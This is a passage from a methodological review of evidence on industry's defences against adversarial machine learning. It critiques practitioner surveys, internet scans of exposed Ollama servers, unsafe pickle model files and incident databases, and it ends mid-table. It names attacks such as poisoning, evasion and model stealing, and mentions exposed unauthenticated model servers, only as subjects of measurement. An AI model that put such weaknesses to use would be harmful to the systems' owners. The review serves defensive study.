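This skew is typical of research on how people understand and use security technology. In *How WEIRD is Usable Privacy and Security Research?*, Hasegawa, Inoue and Akiyama (2023) reviewed 715 papers from 2017 to 2021 (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). They counted each country in each study as one sample and found that 79 per cent of the samples were Western, a category that covers mainly Europe and North America. The non-Western share fell from 25 to 21 per cent over the period, whereas at CHI,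 the leading conference on human–computer interaction, it rose from 16 to 30 per cent between 2016 and 2020.

Seventy-eight per cent of studies of experts, the group closest to ML practitioners, used only Western samples, compared with 85 per cent of studies of ordinary users. But Hasegawa and colleagues could identify the participants' countries for only 54 per cent of the expert studies. They suspect that the true Western share across the field is higher than their figures, because researchers who recruit elsewhere would probably say so.

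These results also depend on whether one counts samples or participants. Japan supplied only six of the 791 samples, but it ranks second by number of participants because a single study recruited 20,645 people there.

Much of the skew comes from where researchers work. In 81 per cent of the user studies with known countries, the authors recruited only in the countries of their own institutions, and in 87 per cent of the papers, all the authors worked at Western institutions. The survey of 271 partly fits this pattern. Its authors worked in Switzerland, Germany and the Netherlands, and 48 per cent of the respondents lived in southern or northern Europe, although the researchers advertised online and reached every region on their list.

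It is less clear how much the skew distorts findings about ML security. Herbert and others, cited by Hasegawa and colleagues, found that country of residence was one of the strongest influences on people's misconceptions about security. That work covered ordinary users, and ML engineers may differ less between countries because they use many of the same software libraries. Laws could create larger differences. Grosse and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act names poisoning and evasion, so European firms may have a legal reason to defend their models that firms elsewhere lack.

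### The a fortiori argument

A sample that leans towards advanced organisations can still support a conclusion about the others. An a fortiori argument reasons from a case where something is less likely to cases where it is more likely. If even the organisations that should be ahead lack defences, the rest probably lack them too. Siva Kumar and colleagues do not make this argument themselves, but it is the most natural way to extend their finding to industry as a whole. It needs four premises:

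1. The organisations they interviewed were more advanced than most in ML and in security.
2. Advanced organisations protect their ML at least as well as other organisations do.
3. The organisations they interviewed were typical of advanced organisations.
4. Most of the organisations they interviewed lacked the right tools.

The fourth premise is the finding itself, which held for 22 of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer. There is also good evidence that the organisations were advanced. The researchers chose ones with relatively mature investments in ML, and all 28 knew the Security Development Lifecycle, Microsoft's process for building security into software at every stage. In the survey of 139 respondents, by contrast, 40 per cent said their organisation was only starting to develop models or was still getting them into production.

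There is also some evidence that firms more advanced in AI are better protected. In that survey, firms with greater AI maturity had more security measures. Hopkins and Booth describe a start-up that could not afford to train the same model several times and pick the best version, a common precaution at large technology companies. A firm that short of money will probably not spend much on defences against attack.

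Organisations that had already experienced attacks or other circumventions of their AI systems also used more measures (p = 0.012), so a small firm under frequent attack may be better protected than a mature one that nobody has targeted. Start-ups built around ML, which the 2020 study left out, could also be ahead of large firms. Some firms have less need for special tools. In the survey of 271 respondents, 25.1 per cent said that outsiders had no access to their training data, model, queries or outputs.

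The weakest premise is that the organisations interviewed were typical of those advanced in ML. Siva Kumar and colleagues write that the 22 without the right tools were "explicitly looking for guidance", and the interviewers came from a company that sells ML services and security products. If organisations agreed to talk because they wanted help, the sample would consist of firms that were ahead in ML but behind their peers in protecting it. It would then not support conclusions about less advanced firms, because advanced firms with good defences would have had little reason to take part.

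For advanced organisations to be evenly split in reality, the response-odds formula requires those without the right tools to have been 7.3 times as likely to take part as those with them, which seems a lot. But if we start from 69 per cent, the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval, a ratio of 2.2 would be enough. Organisations hoping for free advice from Microsoft could plausibly be twice as willing to be interviewed.

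Some participants may have realised they needed guidance only when the interviewers explained the attacks to them. In that case, wanting guidance would not explain why they had agreed to talk.

Refusals in other studies suggest biases in opposite directions. Two multinationals turned down Bieringer and colleagues because of risk assessments, which suggests that samples lack organisations with careful security procedures. This would make advanced organisations look worse protected than they are. The companies that told Hopkins and Booth they did no ML were probably among the less advanced. Losing such firms makes a sample more advanced than the population, as the a fortiori argument requires.

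Studies of small firms give more direct evidence of security gaps at those firms than inferences from large ones. Bieringer and colleagues approached most of their participants directly, so few are likely to have come looking for a supplier's help. The researchers concluded that most participants lacked the understanding needed to secure ML systems in production, and only six of the 14 who completed the questionnaire said that security was on their company's checklist for AI. However, the study covered 11 European companies, which is too few to show how common these gaps are.

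## Do practitioners' answers match what their organisations do?

None of the seven practitioner studies reports checking answers about security against an organisation's records or systems. Inaccurate answers could therefore distort the results even if the sample were random. Research on other kinds of security suggests that people report most accurately on specific things they do regularly. Practitioners' answers are therefore least reliable on how well their whole organisation protects its models and how often anyone attacks them.

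### Four sources of error

Practitioners may not know the answer, because another team runs the defences. One of Mink and colleagues' participants, a data scientist, was unsure whether the data engineers took any further security measures. The bank manager who relied on the security team to stop any attacker had never worked on a project with that team. People who don't know what other teams do may understate their organisation's security by leaving out defences that exist, or overstate it by assuming defences that don't. Practitioners also can't report attacks that nobody detected, so their answers undercount incidents.

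Practitioners who misunderstand a question can overstate or understate their organisation's security. In Grosse and colleagues' survey of 139 practitioners, one respondent dismissed evasion because the company used multifactor access, logging and encryption. These measures would not stop an authorised user from submitting an altered input, so counting them as a defence against evasion would overstate security. One of Mink and colleagues' interviewees regularly compared new data with the previous month's to spot changes. This might reveal poisoning, but an engineer who does it to keep a model accurate may not mention it when asked about defences against AML, which would understate security.

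People also like to look competent, a tendency survey researchers call social desirability bias. It leads them to overstate their security and usually to underreport incidents, since a successful attack is embarrassing. But a security specialist who wants a larger budget has a reason to report attacks. Mink and colleagues assured their interviewees that nobody would judge their answers, and some were very frank. One said that nobody at the companies where they had worked cared about protecting ML algorithms from hackers.

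Confidentiality makes people withhold incidents and details of defences, so it tends to lower the reported figures for both. However, a firm without defences also has something to hide, so a missing answer could come from either kind of firm. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) found that even published reports of AI security incidents lack crucial information about the company and the application. There was also no official register of these incidents. *Position* (Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues, 2024) noted that regulators would soon require reports of AI safety incidents, but that nobody had proposed collecting reports of security incidents.

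| Source of error | Effect on reported security | Effect on reported incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing | Usually too low, but too high if people assume another team handles it | Too low |
| Misunderstanding the question | Either | Either |
| Wanting to look competent | Too high | Usually too low |
| Confidentiality | Usually too low | Too low |

The number of reported incidents is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, unless many respondents count things that are not attacks on ML. The errors in reported security could partly cancel out, and nobody knows which error is largest.

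### What the incident question counted

Grosse and colleagues asked their 139 respondents whether they had already experienced a "circumvention" of their AI-based workflows, products or systems. Twenty-four (17.3 per cent) said yes. This is a share of people, not firms, and it depends on what each respondent would call a circumvention. The question set no time limit, so the figure is not an annual rate.

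The researchers then asked these 24 people to describe the most severe case:

| Description | Respondents | Share of all 139 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack specific to ML | 5 | 3.6% |
| Missing or too vague to classify | 9 | 6.5% |
| Data breach | 6 | 4.3% |
| Other attack unrelated to ML, such as criminals mining cryptocurrency on the company's computers | 4 | 2.9% |

Three of the five AML cases were evasion and two were poisoning. Two of the evasion cases were the misread images from self-driving vehicles, which the respondents doubted anybody had caused on purpose. Without those two, three cases remain, or 2.2 per cent of respondents. In one, a partner firm's employees sabotaged the labelling of training data. In another, job seekers spammed a system to improve their chances. In the third, the respondent wrote only that someone had retrained ML systems to give false outputs.

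The 17.3 per cent figure overstates reported AML attacks because it includes cryptocurrency mining, but 3.6 per cent may be too low. Some of the nine unclear replies were blank or said only "no details"; these respondents could have been keeping details confidential or rushing. If all nine replies concerned AML, the total would be 14 people, or 10.1 per cent. Grosse and colleagues assumed that the six data breaches had nothing to do with ML, but wrote that they could not be sure.

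Asking respondents only about their most severe circumvention also hides some attacks. Of the 24 respondents, seven had experienced one circumvention, six had experienced two, one had experienced three, two had experienced four, and eight had experienced more than four. That makes at least 70 circumventions, and the researchers have descriptions of at most 24. If attackers had evaded a company's model and also mined cryptocurrency on its servers, the respondent would have described only the more severe of the two. The 3.6 per cent is therefore the share of respondents whose worst circumvention was an AML attack, and the share who had experienced any AML attack could be higher.

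The word "circumvention" may have excluded further cases. It describes evasion, in which an attacker gets past a model, better than model stealing, in which the attacker may query the model just as a customer would. Later in the questionnaire, Grosse and colleagues described specific attacks and asked why each was relevant or irrelevant. One respondent wrote that users had been testing comments to find out what triggered the company's spam and abuse models, and had shared the results to help others get past them, which looks like evasion. The researchers do not say whether this person had answered yes to the earlier question about circumvention, but concrete descriptions probably remind people of incidents that a general term does not.

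### Attacks that nobody noticed

Let *t* be the true share of respondents whose ML systems someone has attacked. Let *s* be the chance that an attacked respondent notices the attack, recognises it and reports it, and let *e* be the chance that someone who has not been attacked reports an attack by mistake. Then

reported share = *t* × *s* + (1 − *t*) × *e*

If nobody reports an attack by mistake, a reported share of 3.6 per cent means that 7.2 per cent of respondents have been attacked if half of those attacked report it, 18 per cent if one in five does, and 36 per cent if one in ten does. But the survey would give the same result if nobody had been attacked and 3.6 per cent of respondents reported an attack by mistake. The account of sabotaged labels is a good reason to think that the true share is above zero, but the survey cannot show how far above.

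Practitioners probably have a low chance of noticing an attack, and that chance varies with the type of attack. None of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored their models for AML attacks. Some tracked accuracy, which might reveal poisoning that badly damages a model, but a few altered inputs would hardly change the average. Model stealing and membership inference leave the model working as before. All five AML cases in the survey of 139 were poisoning or evasion. This may be because practitioners overlook model stealing and membership inference, but those attacks could also be rare, or respondents may not have thought of them as circumventions.

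Practitioners' own estimates of risk do not settle how exposed their organisations are to attacks. Of the 139 respondents, 49.6 per cent rated their risk of an attack in the next 12 months as low or very low, and 17.2 per cent rated it as high or very high. Grosse and colleagues take this as a sign that exposure might not be very high, but people who cannot detect attacks on their models would also give low estimates.

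In their later survey of 271 practitioners, Grosse and colleagues asked respondents how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers averaged 50, with a quarter below about 25 and a quarter above about 75. Accurate answers would have given a rough value for part of *s*, but the researchers dropped the question from their analysis as uninformative. They also dropped questions about how secret the model's input format was, how well respondents could predict a model's accuracy before training, and how easily they could judge the quality of their data.

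An even spread of answers over the scale would fit these figures better than the normal distribution Grosse and colleagues describe. A normal distribution with the same mean and quartiles would place about 18 per cent of answers below 0 or above 100. People who pick numbers at random produce an even spread, but so would practitioners whose ability to detect attacks really varied that much. Dropping the questions was sensible, because the answers alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

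The researchers had tested the questionnaire on ten people, who thought out loud as they filled it in. They improved three questions that the first testers had not understood well. This method shows whether people understand a question, but not whether they know the answer.

Some of the answers that Grosse and colleagues did use may also be guesses. They told respondents in the questionnaire that "educated guesses" were enough for the questions on public data, dataset size and the number of queries. They also asked people with several projects to choose one, such as their favourite, and a favourite project may be better maintained than the rest. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only the channels practitioners know about, and that the real threat may be higher.

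### The invented attack

Grosse and colleagues used a made-up attack, which supposedly deletes a model that does not exist yet, to check how carefully the 139 survey respondents were answering. Respondents gave it a mean relevance rating of 0.26, compared with 2.37 for poisoning, and rated every real attack significantly higher than the made-up one. Most respondents therefore distinguished between the descriptions.

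However, the mean of 0.26 is hard to interpret because it includes replies without a rating. Respondents could say that they didn't know or didn't understand instead of choosing one of the four relevance ratings. Grosse and colleagues do not explain which numbers they assigned to such replies, but some must have been negative. If all the values had been between 0 and 4, a mean of 0.26 would allow a standard deviation of at most 0.99, but the reported one is 1.85. Another table in the paper contains a value of −1, so the researchers probably used it here too. The low mean may therefore come largely from people who reasonably said they did not understand the invented attack.

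Grosse and colleagues write that some respondents were highly concerned about the invented attack. If −1 was the lowest value and the ratings ran from 1 to 4, the mean and standard deviation imply that at least 12 per cent of respondents, or about 17 people, rated this attack as relevant or very relevant. Some may have read carelessly, and others may have reasoned that tampered data could do almost anything. High ratings for real attacks may have the same causes, so they do not prove that respondents understood those attacks.

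Respondents with knowledge of AML showed no sign of recognising the fake as nonsense, though they should have been better at spotting it. Their mean rating was 0.52, against 0.15 for the others (p = 0.33). However, the survey counted respondents as knowledgeable only if they ticked AML when asked in which areas they had taken "a lecture or intense course". An engineer who had learned about AML entirely at work would count as having no knowledge of it.

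### Why poisoning came first

The real attacks scored lower the later they came in the questionnaire:

| Attack, in the order of the questionnaire | Mean relevance | People who gave a written reason | Share of them who rated it highly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 2.37 | 120 | 58% |
| Evasion | 1.99 | 103 | 52% |
| Backdoors | 1.76 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Invented attack | 0.26 | Not reported | Not reported |
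| Membership inference | 1.71 | 90 | 50% |
| Model stealing | 1.71 | 85 | 53% |

Grosse and colleagues could not randomise the order of the attacks. In the appendix, they suggest that poisoning scored highest because respondents grew tired, but they also say it may be the most feared attack, as Siva Kumar and colleagues found in 2020. In the main text, they say the ranking confirms the 2020 result and do not mention fatigue.

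The number of people who explained their rating fell by 29 per cent between the first attack and the last, perhaps because people tired or because the later attacks were harder to understand. If missing ratings also became more common, they would have lowered the later attacks' mean ratings. Among people who gave a reason, 58 per cent rated poisoning highly, compared with 50 to 53 per cent for the other attacks, a gap that could be due to chance. Missing ratings may therefore account for much of poisoning's lead.

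Grosse and colleagues asked respondents for their most pressing security challenges before naming any attack, so question order can't explain these answers. Respondents mentioned poisoning seven times, evasion three times and model stealing once. Practitioners may well fear poisoning somewhat more than other attacks, but 11 mentions are too few to be sure. In a future survey, researchers could show each respondent the attacks in a random order to spread the effect of fatigue evenly across the attacks.

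### Counting measures from a tick list

Grosse and colleagues also asked which approaches organisations used to secure their AI. Respondents could tick documentation, guidelines, mitigations, fail-safe plans, a human in the loop, incident response and security testing. The researchers counted the ticks and called the total, from 0 to 7, the number of implemented mitigations.

This total is a poor measure of how hard a model is to attack. Suppose one firm documents its models, has written guidelines, and asks a clerk to approve each decision. It scores 3. Another firm has trained its model to resist altered inputs and hires testers to attack it before each release. It scores only 2, for "mitigations" and "security testing", but is probably better protected against evasion. The clerk may help too, but firms often keep a human in the loop to catch ordinary errors, and a person reviewing outputs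 would not notice someone copying the model.

Each item can also cover very different practices. One of Mink and colleagues' interviewees said their team tested models by letting colleagues enter anything they liked and giving a treat to whoever broke the model. The researchers found that such tests were mostly aimed at ordinary errors. This team could have ticked "security testing" on the questionnaire, as could a firm that systematically simulates attacks. The list also had no "don't know" option, so a practitioner who didn't know about another team's incident plan would leave the box empty and lower the firm's score.

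The choice of metric affects the survey's conclusions about what leads firms to protect themselves. Organisations with more mature AI used more of the listed security measures, but they may mainly have had more documentation and guidelines. Grosse and colleagues also found a link between past circumventions and more measures, which is open to doubt. An attack may have prompted organisations to add measures, but respondents with a good overview of their organisation will also know of more circumventions and more measures. This could produce the same link even if every organisation had the same number of both.

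The evidence that respondents with AML knowledge report more measures is also weaker than it looks, because the p-value for this comparison is 0.0024 in the main text but 0.05 in the appendix.

A researcher could report each item separately instead of adding them up, and ask each respondent what "mitigations" means in their case. It would be better still to ask about specific defences, for example whether the firm limits how many queries a customer can make, and whether anyone has tested the current model with altered inputs.

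### Tests of self-report in security

Researchers have compared what people say about their security with what they do, though mostly for ordinary computer users. In *Can People Self-Report Security Accurately?* (2017), Wash and colleagues recorded the behaviour of 122 people for six weeks and surveyed them. Self-reports correlated with the recordings for relatively few behaviours, mostly tasks that require a specific, regular action. Wash and colleagues explain that security is almost never a user's main task, so people don't notice some important behaviours enough to report them.

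Redmiles, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Asking for a Friend*, compared how soon people say they would install software updates with how soon users install them. They matched 517,932 update records from computers running Symantec's security software to 11 update messages for programs such as Flash and Firefox. They showed the same messages to 2,092 survey respondents and asked how soon they would update. Respondents typically said within a week, whereas most real users took a few weeks. When asked what they would advise a friend to do, respondents typically said to update immediately.

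The survey's errors mostly ran in one direction, so researchers could in principle correct for them. In both the survey and the measurements, people who usually updated quickly also tended to install the particular update quickly, but this relation was stronger in the survey. The survey did not predict the effect of small details, such as the length of a message or whether it mentioned a restart. The respondents were not the people whose computers supplied the records, so Redmiles and colleagues could compare only groups and cannot show which individuals gave wrong answers. The comparison is also limited because the survey took place several years after the measurements.

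Other work has found better agreement. In *Behavior Ever Follows Intention?*, Egelman, Harbach and Peer (2016) tested a questionnaire on security intentions in three experiments and found that each of its four parts correlated with a related behaviour. For example, people with high scores on the password part created passwords that were harder to crack. These correlations show only that higher scores go with safer behaviour on average, so people may still overstate how safely they behave.

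*Evaluating the Information Security Awareness of Smartphone Users* (2019) compares questionnaire answers with monitored phone use and simulated attacks. Participants with low security awareness gave more definite answers and reported safer behaviour than more aware participants. If practitioners are similar, the teams that know least about adversarial machine learning could overstate their models' security the most.

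The little direct evidence on whether professionals describe their own behaviour accurately is not encouraging, although understanding the technology may make them more accurate than other people. *Will You Trust This TLS Certificate?* (2022) reports an experiment in which people working in IT judged whether to trust websites' security certificates. Of 55 participants who said that the time since a certificate had expired affected their trust, only 36 (65 per cent) had inspected the certificate. Some of the other 19 may have been describing their general attitude rather than what they had just done.

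*Individual and Contextual Variables of Cyber Security Behaviour* (2024), an empirical study, cites several researchers who prefer measuring people's actual behaviour to asking about their intentions, partly because employees may not express their true intentions.

The exact error rates do not carry over to ML security, because installing an update is a single action by one person, whereas defending a model may involve several teams. Wash and colleagues' explanation does seem to apply, because security is not the main task of most ML engineers, who are paid to build accurate models. A question such as "Did you test your last model with altered inputs before release?" should therefore get more accurate answers than "How secure are your organisation's models?" The stronger relation in Redmiles and colleagues' survey data suggests that associations between two self-reported answers in practitioner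 surveys may also be weaker in reality.

### Better ways to ask

Interviewers can correct many misunderstandings by probing. Mink and colleagues asked interviewees who claimed to know about adversarial machine learning to explain it, then gave everyone the same definition with examples. Several still misunderstood what an attacker needs or which defences work, and only a detailed discussion cleared this up. A one-sentence definition in a questionnaire is unlikely to prevent such misunderstandings as well as an interview can. But probing cannot uncover a defence or an attack that the interviewee has never heard of.

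A questionnaire can include a short knowledge test, with questions such as whether an attacker needs access to a company's internal systems to carry out evasion. Researchers could then compare the answers of people who pass with those of people who fail. Asking about invented defences can also help researchers estimate overclaiming. Suppose 40 per cent of respondents say their firm uses a real defence, and 10 per cent say it uses one that does not exist. If 10 per cent of respondents whose firms lack the real defence also claim to have it, and everyone whose firm has it says so, the true share is (0.40 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 33 per cent.

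Redmiles and colleagues mention list experiments for embarrassing or confidential matters. A researcher gives half of the respondents four harmless statements and the other half those four plus "someone has attacked a model I worked on". Respondents report only how many statements are true, not which ones. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share who have seen an attack. But the method needs large samples. With 139 respondents and a standard deviation of 1 in the number of true statements, the margin of error would be about 33 percentage points.

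Asking for documents is a stronger check. A firm that says it tests its models could show the latest test report, and one that says it has an incident plan could show the plan and the date of the last exercise. But documents can exist without anyone following them, and many firms would refuse to share them. In an anonymous survey, researchers could at least ask respondents to look up the document and enter its date.

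Researchers can also ask several people at each firm, preferably in different roles. Suppose an engineer recalls six attacks and a security analyst recalls four, and two of the attacks are the same. Together they know of eight. If they notice attacks independently, the estimated total is 6 × 4/2 = 12, which leaves about four that neither noticed. The estimate will be too low if both tend to notice the same conspicuous attacks, and it leaves out attacks that neither could detect.

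Siva Kumar and colleagues came closest to this design when they interviewed a developer and a security specialist at most of their 28 organisations. They published one set of counts for organisations, so readers cannot see how often the two interviewees disagreed.

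## What does evidence from systems, code and incidents add?

Researchers can study ML security without questioning practitioners, by scanning the internet for unprotected servers, examining public code and model files, collecting incident reports, or testing a firm's systems. This avoids the errors people make when they describe their own work. But each method covers only some systems, and usually nobody knows how many it misses. Researchers can therefore show that a weakness exists in many systems, but can rarely tell what share of industry has it.

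### Exposed model servers

Ollama is a free program for running large language models on one's own computer or a rented server. It has no built-in login, so anyone can use the model if the owner opens it to the internet without a firewall. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned every address in IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems, once a day from February 2025 to February 2026. They counted an address as exposed if it gave a valid Ollama response.

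The number of exposed addresses rose from 10,473 on the first day to 16,059 on the last. Over the whole year the researchers found 152,137 different addresses, but 26 per cent of these appeared on only one day, and the total includes a server more than once if its address changed. Neither the daily counts nor the yearly total measures the number of firms. Domain records linked 24 per cent of the addresses to cloud and hosting companies, whose customers could be businesses or individuals, and 6 per cent to home internet connections, while 57 per cent had no such record.

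Calculating the percentage of Ollama servers that were exposed would also require the number of protected servers, which a scan cannot find. The exposed share on the last day would be 8 per cent if there were 200,000 servers in total, but 0.8 per cent if there were two million. Xu and colleagues also cite an industry count of over 175,000 exposed servers. This supports the conclusion that many servers are exposed, but that kind of scan cannot find protected servers either.

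The daily scans are more informative about maintenance. Ollama servers report their version number, so the researchers could see which ones lacked the fixes for five known security flaws. For one flaw, the share of servers with an outdated version fell from 55 to 24 per cent in seven months, mainly because old servers disappeared and new ones started with a newer version. With only two scans seven months apart, the fall would have looked like owners installing the update. But the researchers also followed individual addresses, and for each of the five fixes, at most 2.9 per cent of the outdated ones had upgraded.

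Xu and colleagues give 2.9 per cent as the upgrade rate for servers that stayed online, but the denominator includes the 30 to 65 per cent of outdated addresses that had disappeared by the end. Among those that remained, the rate could be as high as about 8 per cent, which is still low. Some of the missing servers may have been secured, since putting a server behind a firewall removes it from the scan just as switching it off does.

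Results also depend heavily on where researchers look and what they count. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) reports only one confirmed exposed Ollama server from a scan of devices at the edge of networks that use IPv6, the newer internet address system. But most of these devices are routers, which seldom run language models, and the paper warns against concluding that exposure is negligible across IPv6. In a sample of 384 calls to Ollama services in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025), 75 per cent of requests for a list of models succeeded without a login, but only 57 per cent of requests for generated text did. Xu and colleagues never asked a server to generate text, so some of the addresses they counted may not have had a usable model.

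### Model files and security libraries

Developers share over 1.8 million trained models on the website Hugging Face. Many are stored in pickle, a format from the Python programming language whose files can run hidden code when opened. A newer format, safetensors, avoids this danger by storing only numbers. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how common each format was among repositories (the pages that hold a model's files) with at least 1,000 downloads a month.

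In March 2025, 44.9 per cent of the 16,661 such repositories contained pickle files. The paper reports that 21 per cent contained only pickle files, but it also gives a count of 4,553, which would be 27 per cent if it dates from the same month. They include over 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel, so they are not all the work of hobbyists.

The 44.9 per cent is a share of popular repositories, not of systems in use. Repositories with pickle files had about 2.1 billion downloads a month, but about 1.7 billion of these were from repositories that also offered safetensors, and download counts do not show which file a program then opened. A public website also does not show which formats companies use for models they keep private.

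Security libraries are harder to study this way, because anyone can install one without leaving a public trace. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) examined 28 tools on GitHub that test whether models withstand altered inputs and other stress. On 21 January 2026, five were active, 22 had had no changes to their main code for 180 days, and one was closed to changes. The researchers estimate that half of such tools become inactive within about 3.4 years.

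This is evidence about the supply of tools, and only indirectly about whether firms test their models. A finished tool may work well for years without changes, although attacks and the underlying ML software keep developing. Popularity on GitHub is a poor substitute for data on use. CleverHans, one of the best-known libraries, was inactive but had over 6,400 stars, which users give to projects they like. Owotogbe and colleagues say that stars and similar measures do not capture private use or adoption by industry. Researchers could count the public projects that depend on each library, but they would still miss private code, where most companies' production systems are.

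### Disclosure policies, audits and penetration tests

A firm's disclosure policy tells outsiders how to report security flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, searched for the policies of 264 AI vendors taken from product lists by the market research company Gartner. They found no way to report a flaw at 36 per cent of the vendors, and only 18 per cent had a policy that mentioned risks specific to AI. The share with no reporting channel was 8 per cent among companies that provide models and 68 per cent among those that sell data science platforms.

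This design avoids a major weakness of surveys, because vendors could not decline to take part. The percentages cover every firm on a known list, though the researchers may have missed some policies. The list includes companies that sell AI products, but not the many more that only use ML. Piao and colleagues also expect their results not to apply to smaller vendors with simple AI features, which seem to be further behind.

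A published policy also may not reflect how a company handles flaws in practice. Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, had fixed some AI flaws although its policy did not mention such flaws. Other vendors may pay specialists to look for flaws or invite selected researchers to a private programme, and outsiders cannot see the results of either. A policy can also overstate a firm's security if nobody acts on the reports the firm receives.

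An audit or a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a client's systems with permission, gives more direct evidence of whether defences work. But the client usually keeps the report private, and no large collection of results for ML systems seems to be public. Published audits tend to cover shared software. For example, Kellas and colleagues mention independent audits of safetensors, which help to show that the format is safe but don't show how many firms use it.

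Even if all the reports were public, they would cover only firms that had commissioned a test. Suppose testers find serious flaws in 60 of 100 ML systems. The share among untested systems is probably higher than 60 per cent if firms order tests because they take security seriously, but it may well be lower if they order tests after an attack. Laws requiring audits would change which firms get tested, though testers might still examine only what the law requires.

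### Incident and vulnerability databases

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. In March 2026 it contained 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Most of the incidents are not attacks. Piao and colleagues linked about 320 of the incidents up to December 2024 to vendors in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26 per cent of these. The two categories closest to ML security, attacks on AI systems and a lack of capability or robustness, together made up 29 per cent. The lack of capability or robustness category includes ordinary failures with no attacker.

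Such a database depends largely on press coverage for its entries. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) compares nine databases and finds that few cover AI security and that most rely on media articles instead of reports from the organisations affected. Piao and colleagues note that false information spreads publicly and attracts journalists, whereas a company may quietly fix a security flaw or never notice the attacker. Some evidence is also lost before anyone looks for it. The European Union's AI Act requires certain logs to be kept for at least six months, but in *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues warn that this may be too short for an attack that builds up gradually.

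Grosse and colleagues combined earlier reports of AI security incidents with cases they had gathered themselves, but found only 32 in total. Many happened because known best practices in security and privacy were not followed. The cases are useful evidence of how incidents happen, but the total is not an estimate of how many occur.

This number could be missing many attacks. In the survey of 139 practitioners, 3.6 per cent described an attack specific to ML. At that rate, 1,800 of 50,000 practitioners would describe such an attack, though some would be describing the same one. Either very few attacks become public, or the survey attracted people with unusual experiences, or respondents mistook faults for attacks. The two misread-image cases from self-driving vehicles lend some support to the last explanation, but nearly every reported attack would have to be a mistake for it to account for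 the whole difference.

Attacks on models could also simply be rare. Pustozerova and colleagues, who collected 23 experts' views on reporting attacks on AI agents, cite earlier research in which attackers overwhelmingly preferred cheaper methods such as phishing and stolen passwords. An incident database cannot show how common attacks are, because it omits undetected attacks and the number of systems at risk. A rise in recorded incidents may mean more attacks, more AI systems or more reporting.

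Vulnerability databases record software flaws that someone has found and reported. Xu and colleagues list 21 entries for Ollama from CVE, the main public catalogue. An entry does not mean that anybody has exploited the flaw, and a product with no entries may simply have had less scrutiny.

### Reported and observed practice

No study of ML security seems to have asked people about a practice and then checked the same people's systems. The closest case is the choice between safe and unsafe model files, where some researchers have studied what developers say and others have studied what they do.

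*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) includes a survey of 53 people who had loaded or shared models. The researchers did not tell them that the study was about security. Participants saw a short program that loads a shared model in PyTorch, a common ML library, with its protection switched off, and 53 per cent worried that the file might run hidden code. For a similar program in Keras, another library, 83 per cent did. The protection setting is called "weights_only" in PyTorch and "safe_mode" in Keras, and the paper suggests that such names influence how safe people feel. A survey about unsafe files could therefore get quite different answers depending on which library it used as an example.

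*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) examined how repository owners responded to a Hugging Face tool that converts their PyTorch files to safetensors and offers them the converted file. Of 43,596 offers, owners had accepted 13.9 per cent, and 83.5 per cent were still open. The study also examined 1,032 repositories created before safetensors came out and still being updated in 2024. Of the roughly 400 that had used the tool, 98.7 per cent still contained the original PyTorch file.

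The same researchers read 418 online discussions and found a strong interest in safe formats. The evidence does not quite show that developers care about safety but do little about it. Anyone can request a conversion of anyone else's public model, so many owners may never have seen the offer. Others may have hesitated for good reason, since some developers reported that converted models crashed or gave worse results. Owners may also keep the old file for users whose software needs it.

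The people in the discussions were not necessarily the owners either. Casey and colleagues found the discussions by searching for "safetensors", which favours people already using or considering the format. For two of the three websites, they calculated the number of posts needed for a 5 per cent margin of error, but then took the most relevant posts instead of a random sample, so the margin does not apply.

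Research on general software security compares words and behaviour more closely. Redmiles and colleagues found that users install updates later than survey respondents say they would. The Ollama scans also point to slow updating, but nobody asked the servers' owners how promptly they believed they were updating.

For open-source projects, researchers can compare a written security policy with practices visible in the project's code. *On Categorizing Open Source Software Security Vulnerability Reporting Mechanisms on GitHub* (2025) makes this comparison with OpenSSF Scorecard, which automatically rates projects' security practices. According to earlier work cited in *Exploring the SECURITY.md in the Dependency Chain* (2025), projects with a policy tend to score higher, particularly for protecting their main code from unreviewed changes and for using tools that update the software they depend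 on. A stated policy is some evidence of good practice, although a project can have one without the other.

Automatic ratings can be wrong too. *Assumptions to Evidence* (2025) reports that Scorecard used to give full marks on some measures to projects that had nothing to check, such as 10 out of 10 for secure workflow configuration to a project with no automated workflows. Scorecard has since improved, and a manual check of 50 projects per measure confirmed this. Before the improvement, a researcher who trusted the scores over developers' own accounts would sometimes have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

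### When agreement between sources counts

Combining sources helps most when their errors have different causes. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a source would support it with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. Support from this source raises the odds that the claim is true to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. If a second source of the same quality agrees, and its errors are independent of the first's, the odds rise to 9 to 1 (3 × 3), or 90 per cent. If the second source makes exactly the same errors as the first, the probability stays at 75 per cent.

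Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9 per cent of popular Hugging Face repositories contain pickle files, which agrees with earlier estimates of 41 to 55 per cent. Because those estimates also come from Hugging Face, the agreement is good evidence that the researchers counted correctly, but it does not make the figure more likely to hold for companies' private models.

Agreement counts for even more when the sources are likely to be wrong in opposite directions. Imagine a source that tends to overlook a problem, and would report it with probability 0.5 if it exists and 0.05 if it does not. If this source also supports the claim from the first example, the odds rise to 3 × 10 = 30, or 97 per cent. The direction of the error is therefore worth considering for each kind of evidence:

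| Evidence | What it leaves out | Probable effect on how well protected industry looks |
|---|---|---|
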